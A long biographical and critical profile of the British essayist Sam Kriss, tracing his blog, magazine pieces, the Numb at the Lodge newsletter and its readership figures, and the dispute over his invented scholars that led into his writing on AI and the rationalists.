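# Sam Kriss: the career of a British essayist and satirist, from Idiot Joy Showland to writing on AI

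## The blog Idiot Joy Showland and the magazine work of the 2010s

Sam Kriss is a British essayist and satirist who mixes reporting, criticism and invention, often in the same paragraph. He found his first readers in the 2010s through his blog, Idiot Joy Showland, at samkriss.com, and through freelance pieces for magazines, many of them small and left-wing. Since September 2022 his main outlet has been Numb at the Lodge, on the subscription newsletter platform Substack. Since 2025 he has written much about artificial intelligence and the rationalists, a community that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong. Its members care about reasoning better and about the danger of advanced AI. Yudkowsky, among others, objects to Kriss inventing scholars and books and presenting them as real. Kriss also made things up on the blog, but those inventions were much easier to spot.

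### Ten years of a blog

Kriss started Idiot Joy Showland in 2011, when he was twenty-one and, by his own later description, a Bolshevik. In *Goodbye*, the farewell he posted on 18 September 2022, Kriss (2022) recalled that when a small publication first offered him a few dollars to reprint a piece, he wrote in his notebook that he would now be a published writer until he died. He also wrote that he had stopped blogging in 2021. The sinologist Geremie Barmé gives the same year in China Heritage's *Sam Kriss on his Zombie Era*, and the last ordinary posts fit that date. One is about the Duchess of Sussex's interview with Oprah Winfrey, which aired in March 2021. Another, *Free Jussie Smollett*, is a mock defence of the actor, whom a Chicago jury convicted that December over an attack he had staged on himself. The 2022 farewell announced that Kriss was moving his writing elsewhere. He blamed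 the move partly on the advertisements that WordPress, the blog's host, had begun placing under his posts, and partly on a year of pitching sensible essays to editors, which had left him wanting somewhere to be less sensible.

The blog's motto, "This is why I hate intellectuals", was a joke, since Kriss quoted many intellectuals on it. Posts were usually between one and three thousand words long. Many started from a minor news story, such as a two-kilometre pizza on the Naples waterfront or an MP's photograph of a house hung with England flags, which Kriss then read as if it contained the whole of society. He knew this was a routine, and in the pizza post he remarked that cultural theorists always do this with harmless oddities before doing it himself.

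Kriss's politics were revolutionary in feeling but rather vague in programme. After the murders at the French satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo in January 2015, he condemned the killings, complained that his own condemnation sounded like a politician's, and argued that the magazine had mocked a persecuted minority. He wrote that satire only works when it punches up. In the summer of 2016 he defended Jeremy Corbyn, the socialist leader of the Labour Party, against the party's own MPs. Kriss (2016), in *The Whorled Circle Of A Political Cosmology*, a post for the left-wing publisher Verso, attributed the revolt to Corbyn's refusal to be racist enough. A month later, Kriss (2016) made a stranger defence in *Corbynism or barbarism*, arguing that Labour was choosing between politics as such and the administration of a declining class society, so that even people with no interest in Corbyn's programme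 needed Corbyn to survive. Kriss counted himself among them. He called Corbyn's economics old-fashioned, said he preferred something more playful and more revolutionary, and mentioned that he would not be voting.

Some of this has aged badly. Kriss acknowledged in the farewell post that ten years of writing leave a person with things that now look cruel, cowardly or untrue.

### A manual, a café and a bat

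Kriss seldom made his arguments directly. *The language of God*, a post from around 2015 about internet spam, opened with the greeting from a fraudulent e-mail, interrupted its paragraphs with scraps of advertising, and ended with several lines of gibberish. In it, Kriss claimed that machines already produced much of the text online, that this text spread without meaning anything, and that human language is fundamentally no different. The first claim was reasonable. He reached the last by stating four axioms without defending them, but by that point readers had spent several pages picking sentences out of junk, and that experience was more persuasive than the axioms.

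Kriss uses the device with more discipline in *Book of Lamentations*, which he published in The New Inquiry in October 2013. It reviews DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, as if it were a dystopian novel. This reverses the approach of Jorge Luis Borges, who reviewed books that did not exist.

Kriss began by asking who the characters and narrator were, as a reviewer of fiction would. The characters are patients, who appear for a line or two with a symptom, never speak, and vanish. The narrator is somebody who has compiled an enormous list of everything that can go wrong with a mind and keeps revising it. Kriss diagnosed the narrator with obsessive-compulsive disorder, using the manual's own entry, which describes repetitive behaviour meant to ward off a dreaded event. He then turned the joke into a criticism of psychiatry. The narrator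 sorts people by what they do and ignores why they do it, so a person who soils the kitchen floor for pleasure gets the same diagnosis as one who does it to keep demons away. Health appears only as the absence of disorder. Near the end, Kriss asked his readers to imagine, as part of the fiction, that the Association had real powers and that somebody might use the book.

That last move is the purpose of the device. A critic who says that psychiatric classification is cold and powerful has to persuade people, but Kriss described the power as a far-fetched premise and left readers to remember that it was true. The drawback is that a reviewer of novels doesn't have to be fair to the other side. Kriss wrote that nothing in the manual suggests madness might have social causes, but DSM-5 defines post-traumatic stress disorder by exposure to a traumatic event, and many traumatic events are things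 people do to each other. He also didn't say what a doctor should use instead. A commenter in MetaFilter's *Book of Lamentations* (2013), a forum thread from the day after publication, called the piece one more denial of mental illness, with its good points about society buried in cleverness. "Denial" seems wrong, since Kriss took the suffering seriously and objected to the way it was classified, but the complaint that cleverness buried his good points is fairer.

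Other editors liked the essay enough to run extracts. Andrew Sullivan's blog, The Dish, published one eight days after the essay appeared, as *The DSM-5 As Dystopian Novel* (2013). Reason followed with *Beckett, Borges, and the American Psychiatric Association*, and Gizmodo with *This manual of psychological disorders is actually a dystopian novel*. Writers on diagnosis still referred to the essay years later, as in Asterisk's *You Aren't In The DSM*.

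The Cereal Killer Café opened on Brick Lane in East London in December 2014, selling bowls of breakfast cereal for £3.50 in one of the poorest boroughs in the city. Within a week, as The Daily Beast's *Cereal Cafe's Big Bowl of Hate* (2014) recorded, objections to charging that much in a poor area were widespread. Kriss went to queue there that month and, because the objection was already familiar, gave it only half a sentence. He wrote that the real problems were a misspelling of "raisins" on the menu, the décor, and the owners, a pair of identical bearded twins. He reasoned that twins so alike must be hiding a third brother, and invented one, a creature in the cellar driven half-animal by his love of cereal, whom the other two murdered and buried under the foundations.

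Kriss also invents scenes on the street outside, where a restaurant serves bricks from four continents and an Islamist militia fights a choir of skinheads who sing in counterpoint. When he reaches the front of the queue, the prose turns flat, and he reports that it is a café selling breakfast cereal and that the cereal is all right. By then, the reader is prepared to find the one true thing in the piece the least believable. Kriss was making an argument of sorts about gentrification, that people had lost the ability to find any of it odd. Passers-by in the piece simply nod when told that the queue is for a cereal café. He writes very little about rents. The inventions are so plainly impossible that no reader could come away with a false belief about the Keery twins, but readers could believe in the kind of theologian Kriss would later invent, with a plausible name and century.

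In *A review of 'Batman v Superman,' by a bat*, posted on 28 March 2016, Kriss (2016) spent a paragraph pretending that the film shows a man in underwear chasing a small flying mammal round a warehouse. He then declared himself unqualified, as a human, to judge a thing so alien to human needs, and handed the narration to a bat. Hanging from the cinema ceiling, the bat complains that it can't see the screen properly and that the noise ruins its echolocation, and it fears the expensive effects are wasted on it. It goes on to discuss Aristotle in the same tone.

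The bat then makes a short argument from political theory. It reasons that law is for humans, while animals and gods live outside it. Superheroes also stand outside the law, and the plot always excuses this by producing a monster the law can't reach. Yet they never found a new order or abolish the old one. They remain in a state of exception, knocking down cities, and for this reason the bat calls the film, like all superhero films, "fundamentally fascist". Its only support for extending the claim to all superhero films is an aside about Marvel's Avengers. The argument would be just as strong or weak with a human narrator, but the bat adds indifference, because it can't be interested in whether the film was any good, the question most reviewers were asking. It ends by mentioning Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, which it takes to be about itself, and tells its readers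 they will never understand how little it cares about them.

A smaller trick in the middle of the review matters more in hindsight. The bat announces that the philosopher Jacques Derrida has already dealt with the film in *Force of Law*, a real essay some twenty-five years older, and jokingly quotes lines from it as remarks on the title and on the scene where the heroes discover that their mothers share a name.

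Kriss's writing became increasingly fictional. In *The opinions of others* (March 2019), he dropped the review, the visit and the thesis altogether and described a nameless "you" walking down a marble corridor populated by other people's views.

### In defence of being horrible

Kriss (2016) defended all this in *In defence of personal attacks*, prompted by the case of Matt Bruenig, a left-wing blogger who lost his job after calling the head of a think tank a scumbag. Kriss listed some of the people he had abused on the blog, including the philosopher Slavoj Žižek four times, and conceded that the abuse was gratuitous. He had imagined his targets in grotesque sexual situations, or being beaten up or humiliated on live television. Readers told him this spoiled his points.

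Kriss answered with the example of Henry Kissinger. He argued that in polite debate, people treat Kissinger as a set of ideas to weigh against other ideas, and stop talking about the dead of south-east Asia. Imagining him naked and ridiculous, Kriss said, makes him a body again, and much harder to separate from the bodies he destroyed. He added that people who insist on civility tend to mind violence much less than rudeness.

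This is quite a good defence of insulting Kissinger, but it doesn't cover everyone on the list, which includes the cereal café twins, who hadn't killed anyone. A post from the same month offers a better defence by example. Kriss disliked the columnist Nick Cohen for attacking the left while claiming to belong to it, so he wrote a horror story in which Cohen is hiding in the reader's house, insisting that the reader invited him in. The insulting image is also the argument, so removing it wouldn't leave a clearer one.

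### The magazines

Kriss began freelancing for magazines that might welcome that kind of writing. For The New Inquiry, a small American essay magazine, Kriss followed the DSM-5 review with two pieces in early 2015, one on the very human roles animals play in a David Attenborough series and the other a manifesto for abolishing outer space. For the literary site Full Stop, Kriss wrote about internet trolls, dinosaurs as a problem for philosophy, and the numbered list as a totalitarian form. The subjects there that can be dated range from a 2014 creationism debate to the 2015 release of *Jurassic World*. One Full Stop piece is about Richard Dawkins and the madness that "rationalist dogma" leads to, but "rationalist" there refers to militant atheism, not LessWrong.

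Kriss's most plainly political work appeared in Jacobin, the American socialist magazine, though he often wrote about politics through games. He argued that the player of the computer game *Age of Empires II* takes the role of the feudal mode of production itself, and that *Pokémon Go* offered a false version of childhood. He was also sceptical of the crowds in Kiev, whose images of popular self-determination he called empty, and of referendums, which he thought gave people little say once the polls had closed. In these years he also wrote for Vice, The Guardian and Foreign Policy.

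In September 2016 he reached two much larger readerships. *Flat-Earthers Have a Wild New Theory About Forests* (Kriss, 2016), written for The Atlantic, described a belief then spreading among flat-earthers that real trees were once unimaginably huge and that today's trees are tiny imitations. Kriss read the theory as a myth of mourning, in which the world used to be alive and is now a corpse. He pointed out that the theory treats things that look alike as the same, and compared this to Michel Foucault's account of how medieval scholars read nature as a web of resemblances. In his view, the believers had reinvented a lost way of thinking because they missed it. This reading is generous, and it would be hard to test against what flat-earthers actually feel.

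In the other piece, for The New York Times Magazine, Kriss recommended the Nakagin Capsule Tower in Tokyo, a stack of tiny prefabricated flats from 1972 that he found damp and half full of rubbish. He recommended it as a failure. He argued that buildings like it, or like the communal housing of the Russian Revolution, failed because people could not live up to the hopes built into them, and so the buildings preserve the idea that life might be arranged differently. He closed by saying that the hope for something better was still alive somewhere. Barmé, who quotes the essay at length in China Heritage, suspects the Times's editors of imposing that ending and compares it to the "bright tail" that Chinese propagandists have to attach to a gloomy story. He offers no evidence beyond the tone, and Kriss, who had spent that summer defending Corbyn, could well have meant it.

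### An admirer's reading

The fullest account of this period is *The Prophet and the Barbarians* (The Metropolitan Review, August 2025) by Thomas Peermohamed Lambert, a novelist who is writing a doctorate on Borges. Lambert is a fan who calls Kriss the best essayist of his generation. He started reading Kriss as a teenager, when he had already eaten at the cereal café several times.

In Lambert's reading, the official creed of the 2010s was that things could not be otherwise, and Kriss answered it through his style. Writing in a bat's voice, or describing a trip to the chicken chain Nando's in the manner of Samuel Beckett, makes the present look small and local because it brings in so many other ways of seeing. Lambert calls this "provincializing neoliberalism". The phrase describes the effect of the cereal piece well, but it seems generous as an account of the piece's politics, since the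 alternatives it presents are a murdered brother and a street war.

His one firm complaint is that the young Kriss had an irritating habit of attaching a passage from Derrida, Lacan or Heidegger to every point. The Corbyn essay supports this in Derrida's case, quoting him for the commonplace observation that the world is going very badly. But Kriss sometimes used theory as a joke. In *The Harambe variations*, a 2016 post about the gorilla that staff at Cincinnati Zoo had shot that May, he sorted possible interpretations of the dead ape into four types, gave each its own gemstone, and ended the last with two sentences saying that he loved Harambe. It is hard to tell how much of the essay is theory and how much is a parody of it, and Kriss may not have wanted to decide.

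Kriss did take one idea from Derrida that he went on using. In *Writing and identity* (2017), he disputed the view that people should write only from their own experience. Following Derrida, he argued that a writer, unlike a speaker, is never present to answer for his words, so the "I" on the page always contains fantasy and pretence and can't guarantee anything. In his view, demanding such a guarantee turns literature into court testimony. Lambert thinks this argument already answers the people who now object to Kriss's invented sources. It does answer objections to the bat, but it applies less clearly to a footnote, because a reader can know that the "I" is partly invented and still expect the theologian to have existed.

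## The change of outlets after 2017 and the newsletter Numb at the Lodge

Lambert writes in The Metropolitan Review that after "a public cancellation in 2017" Kriss worked for several years mainly for the right-wing press, including The Spectator, a British conservative weekly, and First Things, an American religious magazine. The Spectator pieces with known dates are somewhat later than this suggests. The magazine's Australian edition lists thirteen by Kriss, published between May 2022 and August 2024. By the end of 2022 he had also started his newsletter and was writing for an American literary magazine, so The Spectator was one of several outlets for most of that period.

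### Film reviews for The Spectator

None of the thirteen pieces is about party politics. Four are film reviews, and most of the rest are about popular culture. Kriss usually attacked popular culture, but he made an exception for country-pop.

Kriss liked to begin far from his subject. A December 2022 column against ASMR, the whispering and tapping videos that give some viewers a pleasant tingle, opened with James Olds, a psychologist who in 1954 wired electrodes into rats' brains and gave them a lever to switch on the current. By the end of the paragraph, it is fairly clear that Kriss is comparing ASMR viewers to the rats. An August 2024 piece headlined "Please stop making Alien movies" began by describing the monster in the *Alien* films, which has no curiosity about the world, treats every human as a warm body to breed in, and wants only to make more of itself. The description also serves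 as his criticism of the franchise. He had done much the same to Nick Cohen on the blog, using an insulting description as the argument. The descriptions in The Spectator are shorter than those on the blog, and the narrator is usually human.

When Kriss did write about politics, he did little to flatter conservative readers. In a column on the documentary-maker Adam Curtis, Kriss, himself a former Bolshevik, called most politically motivated people losers, whatever they believed, and imagined them as teenagers drawing Lenin or the free-market economist Ludwig von Mises on their school bags. His review of an exhibition by the industrial photographer Maurice Broomfield starts with Broomfield at fifteen, bending copper pipes for Rolls-Royce in Derby. Broomfield sees a photograph of an old employee retiring with a gold watch, and Kriss describes the man as somebody who never had any real control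 over his own life, in a paragraph that could have run unchanged in Jacobin. In another column, written about six months into the war in Gaza, Kriss wrote as a Jew with mostly Muslim neighbours. He said they weren't friends, but they took in each other's parcels and complained to the council together, and he had become extremely grateful for it.

Lambert makes fun of people who wonder whether Kriss has turned reactionary because he reviewed a Wes Anderson film for The Spectator, and the review supports Lambert. It opens with Kriss suggesting that the magazine save money by feeding new films into a computer set to "contemptuous". Lambert also thinks Kriss seemed ill at ease in the right-wing magazines, but that is harder to see, since jokes like this one sound comfortable enough.

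### Harper's, The Point and The Lamp

The literary magazines gave Kriss more room. In October 2022 The Point, an American magazine of ideas, published his essay on mass shootings, and RealClearBooks ran an extract, *When Reason Fails* (2022). Kriss observed that America has the mass-shooting essay instead of a mass-shooting novel. The writer of such an essay picks one cause, such as social media or Fox News, and explains how it might sensibly be removed. Kriss counted more than fifty in The New York Times that year, and said that most such essays were, understandably, about guns. Nine years after reviewing a psychiatric manual as a novel, he was again reading practical writing as literature. The approach has the same weakness here, because an essay about guns can follow a formula and still be right about guns.

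The Point also published his *American Idols*, about John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981. The usual explanation, which Hinckley himself gave in a letter to the actress Jodie Foster, is that he wanted to impress her. Kriss rejected it and wrote that Hinckley had found a door leading out of the world and into eternity. This replaced a documented motive with a metaphor that nobody could check, though it may still be a good account of what fame looked like to a man like Hinckley.

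In November 2023, the American monthly Harper's ran Kriss's *Overwhelming and Collective Murder*, a review of a Penguin Classics selection from René Girard, the French theorist of violence and religion. Girard held that people learn what to want by copying one another, and that this makes them rivals. He thought a community close to collapsing into violence then recovers its peace by uniting against a single victim.

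Kriss also wrote about human sacrifice in *קורבן אדם באמצעים אחרים* ("Human Sacrifice by Other Means"), an essay that the Israeli magazine Hazman Hazeh published in Hebrew in April 2024. Kriss described how missionaries among the Aztecs noticed alarming echoes of Christianity in the cult of the god Huitzilopochtli. Some supposed that an early apostle had crossed the ocean and that his message had decayed over the generations into a gospel of slaughter. Others thought the devil might have built a parody of the true faith. Kriss took the resemblance seriously. Christians believe that the public torture and execution of one man, who was God, redeemed them. The Aztecs' victims also became gods, or at least images of gods (*ixiptla* in Nahuatl), and the Aztecs sometimes ate them, as Christians eat the body of Christ. Girard's answer to the puzzle was that the Gospels, unlike the older myths, present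 the victim as innocent.

Kriss used similar ideas in his newsletter. In July 2023, after French police had shot dead a seventeen-year-old, Nahel Merzouk, he asked in *Intimacy* (Kriss, 2023) what turns a crowd into a riot. He answered that no member of a crowd can be the first to act violently, and that the crowd imitates the police when they attack. This is too simple, because crowds have often attacked a minority over a rumour while the police stood by. Two years later he sketched an essay on the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. He wrote that social psychologists assume people must see their enemies as different before they can kill them, whereas violence really begins in how alike everyone is. His best example was the Hauka, a religious movement in French West Africa in the 1920s whose members put on pith helmets and let the spirits of colonial officials possess them.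 The Hauka were real, and they show that people imitate those who have power over them, but not that the imitation causes the violence.

Kriss saw Taylor Swift's Eras Tour in Paris for The Lamp, an American Catholic magazine. His piece, *Forgetting Taylor Swift*, is about fans who spend thousands of dollars on the tour, count down the days, and afterwards can't remember the concert. In a passage quoted in *The Swifts* (2024), a post on the blog Flying Totems, he works out that the strong dollar had made the trip affordable for visitors, even with flights and a hotel, and concludes that Paris had begun selling its own poverty.

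A newsletter piece treats the same subject more strangely. Its narrator claims to have been the world's first full-time Taylor Swift reporter for a few months in late 2014, and to have been left with a gap in his memory and a book of frenzied notes. The forgetting, which the magazine essay attributes to the fans, here happens to the narrator, and the piece hints at a conspiracy.

His other known piece for The Lamp, *Manky Stuff*, reviews a history of drugs in America by Benjamin Yen-Yi Fong. It starts with a game in which students boast by listing every drug they have taken. Kriss sorts his own list into categories, including one for drugs whose legal use was mostly limited to horses. The Daily Eudemon, in *Drug-Fueled Travelogue of the Post-Soviet Iron Curtain Region*, called it the most enjoyable essay of the year and was unsure whether to be impressed or appalled.

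### What subscribers pay for

Kriss took the name Numb at the Lodge from a song by the post-punk band The Fall. The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu pointed this out when he introduced *The Roaring of Things*, Kriss's guest essay on tarot, on his own Substack, The Hinternet. Smith-Ruiu had just decided against having regular guest writers but made an exception for Kriss. Kriss later wrote about tarot again in The Spectator, where he dealt the reader three cards and told them they were in a bit of a mess.

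Many of the newsletter's essays and stories are free. Paying subscribers also get most of the political takes, the complete travel series from China and India, and an abandoned project about dreams. In *How to read Numb at the Lodge*, Kriss calls all the paid posts slightly less interesting than the free ones, and says he discourages people from paying because money tends to make his writing worse. A founders' tier costs £600 a year and, by his account, brings no benefits. The arrangement makes more commercial sense than he suggests, because his readers like the political takes best and he charges for most of them.

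In his travel letters, Kriss explains a country through one strange thing in it. From Chongqing, he wrote about the Chinese language. From Jaisalmer, in the Indian desert, he wrote about the *jati*, the hereditary groups that make up the caste system. He asked readers to imagine that every air-traffic controller came from one of a few secretive families who refuse to eat in front of pilots and might kill a daughter who tried to marry one. In this analogy, a person can "be" a pilot and a neighbour an air-traffic controller when both farm millet and neither has been near an airport, which quickly conveys how a caste can keep the name of a trade its members no longer practise. In the guide, he also lists an essay on Australia among the travel pieces, although he has never been there and based it on several seasons of the reality show *Married at First Sight*.

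Much of the rest falls between essay and story. *The black mountain*, for Christmas Eve, is a history of Santa Claus and the North Pole that includes both a theory of underground oceans that the scholar Athanasius Kircher really held and a land where people can leap onto the moon every nineteen years. Kriss warns new readers that he sometimes argues at length for things he doesn't believe, or hides exactly one lie in a carefully researched essay. A few paragraphs later he promises never to mix true and fictional statements, and recommends the Taylor Swift story as proof.

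Because of the warning, readers can't tell whether a small error in one of the ordinary essays is a mistake or the lie. In *Intimacy*, for example, Kriss wrote that "riot" is an Old English word, but English took it from French in the Middle Ages.

### Fewer posts, more readers

Kriss marks each anniversary with a report on the newsletter. *Three years of apathy, lassitude, and failure* (Kriss, 2025), published in September, gives figures for all three years. The third-year figures leave out the India series, which he said barely anyone read. The averages in the table are calculated from his totals.

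| Year (September to September) | Posts | Words | Words per post | Views | Views per post | Subscribers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 45 | just over 195,000 | about 4,300 | not given | not given | under 12,000 |
| 2023–24 | 30 | just over 150,000 | about 5,000 | 1,085,059 | about 36,000 | about 25,000 |
| 2024–25 | 17 | just under 83,000 | about 4,900 | well over 2 million | more than 117,000 | just under 45,000 |

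Kriss invents a great deal, but the subscriber figure is probably sound, since Lambert had put it at more than 40,000 a month earlier.

Between the second and third years, Kriss cut the number of posts by nearly half but kept them about the same length, and total views roughly doubled. Views per post more than tripled while the subscriber list grew by about four-fifths, which suggests that the posts were reaching many people who were not subscribers. The true increase in views per post may be larger, because the second year's posts had an extra year to collect readers from the archive.

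Kriss's three most-read posts of the year were a political take published the day after the 2024 American election, the *Married at First Sight* essay, and a polemic against the rationalists. He concluded, "The less I write, the more I'm read", but the election and the quarrel with the rationalists would have drawn readers however seldom he posted. The election post's success embarrassed him, and in the guide he calls the post probably the least interesting thing on the site.

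He seems to have kept to the slower pace. Counting the nine posts from India, the newsletter had reached about 101 posts by September 2025. Its page on Reletter, a site that tracks newsletters, showed 111 by June 2026, roughly ten more in nine months. By then its subjects included Iran and the idea that an empire is a nation having a manic episode. Three years of posts come to more than 420,000 words, and Kriss compared the first year's posts alone to *Moby-Dick* in length, but as of August 2025 he had not written a book. Lambert reports that his detractors take this as proof that he isn't serious.

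### A limit on takes

In September 2024 Kriss promised his readers that at most a third of what he wrote in the coming year would be takes, meaning straightforward arguments that something is good or bad. He promised that another third would "annoyingly complicate the givens of authorship, genre, or form".

He had already been doing the second. One post, about a London mayoral election, is narrated by a fossilised Saxon body stuck behind a tile in Camden Town Underground station. He did more of this under the new rule. *Lessons in violence*, subtitled "A hostage situation" on the front page of *Numb at the Lodge* (2025), appeared in June 2025, and a monologue by a zombie followed in July. He also published a round-table discussion set in a hot-air balloon.

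A year later Kriss scored himself and passed. This time he included the India series, for a total of twenty-six posts. Thirteen were straightforward essays, three were fiction, and ten (38 per cent) mixed the two or were otherwise difficult in form. He counted only six posts (23 per cent) as takes. Two came from the India series and dealt with British rule and Partition. The others covered the American election, a book by the conservative journalist Douglas Murray, English hostility to migrants, and rationalism. In his one-line summaries he calls all six subjects bad, but he adds that this makes rationalism good, because he likes it when things are bad.

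Kriss scored himself generously by counting posts, since the promise concerned a share of the written material. A long take therefore counted no more than a short story. He alone also decided what qualified as a take. Even so, with a count of six in twenty-six, quite a few of his classifications could be disputed before the rule was broken.

Readers still preferred the takes. The median take had three thousand more readers than the median experiment with form, and nearly five thousand more than the average piece of plain fiction, which Kriss called the least popular thing anyone can write on Substack. He acknowledged that these gaps were small compared with an average of more than 117,000 views a post, and admitted that he could no longer blame his audience for pushing him towards politics.

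So Kriss blamed himself, and most of the 2025 report is a list of posts he had failed to write. One was an open letter against open letters, for which he had invented more than a hundred signatories but written almost none of the text. Another was a short story about a world where people trade shares in everything that happens, from waking up to a bird landing on a branch. He had planned to issue the story as a cryptocurrency, so that readers could buy or sell depending on how much they were enjoying it. The Kirk essay was also on the list, until he noticed that he had more or less written it by summarising it.

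Kriss regretted not having done the cryptocurrency story, which he thought would have been something new for him. He accused himself of performing "a kind of studied eclecticism" and gave examples, including the claims that America invented Europe in the fifth century and that the first President Bush was an elf. He wrote that he could do this sort of thing in his sleep. He also asked everyone to unsubscribe and, if they had paid, to dispute the charge with their credit card company. Instead of setting the usual quotas for the fourth year, he promised only to attempt something totally different from anything he had tried before, in the newsletter or elsewhere.

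## How Kriss came to write about AI and the rationalists

Kriss was complaining about people who put too much faith in reason almost ten years before he fell out with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In autumn 2016 he wrote an essay for The Baffler, an American left-wing magazine, against Richard Dawkins, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the television science presenter Bill Nye. According to e-flux's *The folly of militant atheism*, he thought the three were so attached to the idea of a rational universe that they played down the disorder and domination in it, but he didn't defend religion. He wrote that they stood against untruth, when being true is the least anyone can say for the world.

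A few months later, in a piece for The Outline that he called his magnum opus, he asked whether people have a duty to stare at the sun. Longreads' *too much light makes the baby go blind* (2017) reprints a passage in which he finds an authoritarian streak in rationalistic philosophy. His examples are Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule everyone else, and Kant, who admired Frederick the Great for letting his subjects argue as long as they obeyed. Kriss therefore had much of his case against rationalism ready by 2017, but he came to AI separately, through the internet.

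### Demons, nerds and Chinese

In April 2022 the small left-wing magazine Damage published "The internet is made of demons", Kriss's review of a book by the philosopher Justin E. H. Smith. Smith, under the name Justin Smith-Ruiu, also ran Kriss's tarot essay on The Hinternet. Fea (2022), in *The internet is demonic*, highlighted the review's central passage, where Kriss wrote that people think they use the internet to speak to one another, but really "we are the ones being spoken through". His evidence was that teenagers on TikTok all talk in the same singsong voice.

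In his old blog post about spam, Kriss had said that human language is no different from the junk that machines put out. Here he imagines the machine taking over the speaker. The Bulwark's *The Internet of (Demonic) Things* quotes him calling the idea "probably" a joke while insisting that there was some truth in it. Other people were saying similar things more seriously. Mockingbird's *The Demons Are Not What You Think They Are*, which is sceptical of the whole idea, sets Kriss beside the critic Alan Jacobs, who had written that anyone provoked to wrath by a tweet is dealing with powers greater than their own. The scepticism seems right, at least about TikTok. Teenagers copied each other's voices long before they had phones, and Kriss has written so much about imitation that he could have explained this without demons.

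That September, on the day he closed the blog, Kriss opened the newsletter with *The internet is already over* (2022). Its first lines, which RealClearBooks' *The Internet Is Already Over* (2022) reprinted, describe a magazine headline that asked whether anyone would survive a coming "vibe shift". Kriss wrote that everybody else had laughed at the vibe shift, but he was more interested in survival. He predicted that within ten years, or perhaps five, the internet would look like "a brief dumb enthusiasm", like phrenology or airships. E-mail and online banking might survive, but culture and politics would have moved elsewhere. zenarchery, in *It is, and it isn't*, agreed with most of the essay and singled out this prediction as the part to argue over. The five years end in September 2027. So far, Kriss's own career is decent evidence against the prediction, because it now depends on an online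 newsletter.

*nothing 1*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, strings together quotations from the essay to describe a world where algorithms predict people so well that nothing new can happen.

In "All the Nerds Are Dead", Kriss treats the hipster and the nerd as two ways of coping with far more recorded culture than anybody could now get through. Lambert, in The Metropolitan Review, calls the essay a celebration of the end of comic-book nerd culture and one of Kriss's most popular pieces. He quotes a long sentence from it that describes a glum Saturday night on the couch, with Netflix queuing up the next episode, and ends in "the nothing that ever was". Kriss returned to the subject in July 2025 with the zombie monologue, subtitled "The third stage of culture in the age of infinite information" on the front page of *Numb at the Lodge*.

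In a 2023 essay from his travels in China, Kriss approached the workings of AI through grammar, arguing that neural networks handle context the way the Chinese language does. Chinese verbs don't change with tense and most nouns have no plural, so a reader relies heavily on the surrounding characters to work out what each one is doing. A language model does something comparable when it turns each word into a list of numbers and adjusts them according to the words around it, so that "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". Kriss's comparison explains the networks rather well, but it is less useful for understanding Chinese in particular, because every language depends on context, as English does with "bank". Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017 and tested it on translating English into German and French.

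### Laurentius Clung

In July 2025 the British government banned the protest group Palestine Action under terrorism law, which made it a crime to express support for the group. A week later, on 13 July, Kriss published *The law that can be named is not the true law*, in which he tried to work out what he was still allowed to say. He wrote out the doubtful sentences in full, then explained that he would never say them. The longest example is a list of earlier protesters who had broken into military bases and got off lightly. It ends with the 2003 attack on RAF Fairford. One of the defence lawyers in that case was Keir Starmer, the prime minister whose government had just imposed the ban. Kriss added that every word of the example was true.

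Kriss then argued that secret law is the normal kind, although people assume that a law nobody can freely discuss betrays what law is. The American Congress passes classified additions to its intelligence and defence bills every year. Rome published its first written laws only after the common people threatened to leave the city. His main example was the Poro, a men's secret society in West Africa, which he described from the work of ethnographers such as George Harley and Kenneth Little. The society had ninety-nine ranks, which men paid to rise through, and a person could die for breaking a rule that only the senior members knew.

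Somebody knows the rule even there, so Kriss reasoned that the purest prohibition would be one whose content is forbidden to everyone, including its enforcers. He then wrote, "Such a law has, in fact, existed", and the essay moved into fiction without changing tone.

The story concerns Henry Poyntz, third Earl of Craven, who makes heretics debate after dinner to amuse his guests. He acquires a preacher who believes that everyone is God, and a Dutch theologian, Laurentius Clung, who believes that God has damned everyone. Clung publishes a pamphlet cursing the Church of England and signs it with the Earl's address. The Earl's enemies dig up an ancient church law against a sect called the Isotimians, whose heresy was so dangerous that anyone who had even heard it had to die. The law worked, so nobody remembers what the Isotimians believed. The court therefore has to prove that Clung holds their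 doctrine without finding out what his doctrine is.

At one point the judge has Clung explain himself, but chants with his fingers in his ears while Clung speaks. Later the judge has the doctrine passed along a chain of condemned prisoners, each less able to follow it than the last. It reaches him as the news that God is annoyed with the world. The Earl dies of apoplexy before any verdict.

Kriss took care with the historical background. Edwin Sandys, Matthew Hutton and the Earl of Huntingdon, who all sit in his courtroom, really did hold the offices he gives them at the same time, between 1577 and 1588. The colony of Roanoke, where Clung ends up, dates from the same years. The title Earl of Craven is wrong for the period, since the first earl received it in 1664, but few readers would know that, and most would have to rely on the jokes. Clung's works include a heavy tome called *Against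 nostrils*, and the judge's surname is Starsmeare, which Kriss pretends to have tried and failed to trace to Starmer. Readers who laughed at these would probably realise that Clung is invented, but those skimming for the history might not, and Clung is much more believable than the bat or the third brother in the cereal café.

Kriss had also invented a Victorian political economist, Thomas Hooper Cooper, for an essay on falling populations. Lambert argues that Kriss makes up his examples because finding an apt one in the mass of human culture is no longer impressive now that a chatbot can do it all day. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kriss was already making things up in 2014, but it may help explain why his inventions became scholarly.

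### "Handmade slop"

In the sentence that Lambert quotes, Yudkowsky objected to fiction mixed into non-fiction "with no warning label on where the transition occurs", which can leave "false information stuck in somebody's head and propagating". Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants a chief executive to rule the United States as a monarch, said that Kriss had invented "his own genre of handmade slop". Slop is the usual word for careless text and pictures that people churn out with AI.

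Yarvin's complaint is an insult about quality, and it doesn't fit very well, since writing court transcripts in Elizabethan spelling, with the right archbishop, takes care. Yudkowsky's is about the effect on the reader, and it rests on a view he had held for a long time. GreaterWrong's *Fiction (Topic)*, a page of LessWrong posts about fiction, opens with his maxim that "Nonfiction conveys knowledge, fiction conveys experience". It also lists his 2007 post on the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence, which complains that people argue about AI by citing *The Terminator* as if the film had really happened.

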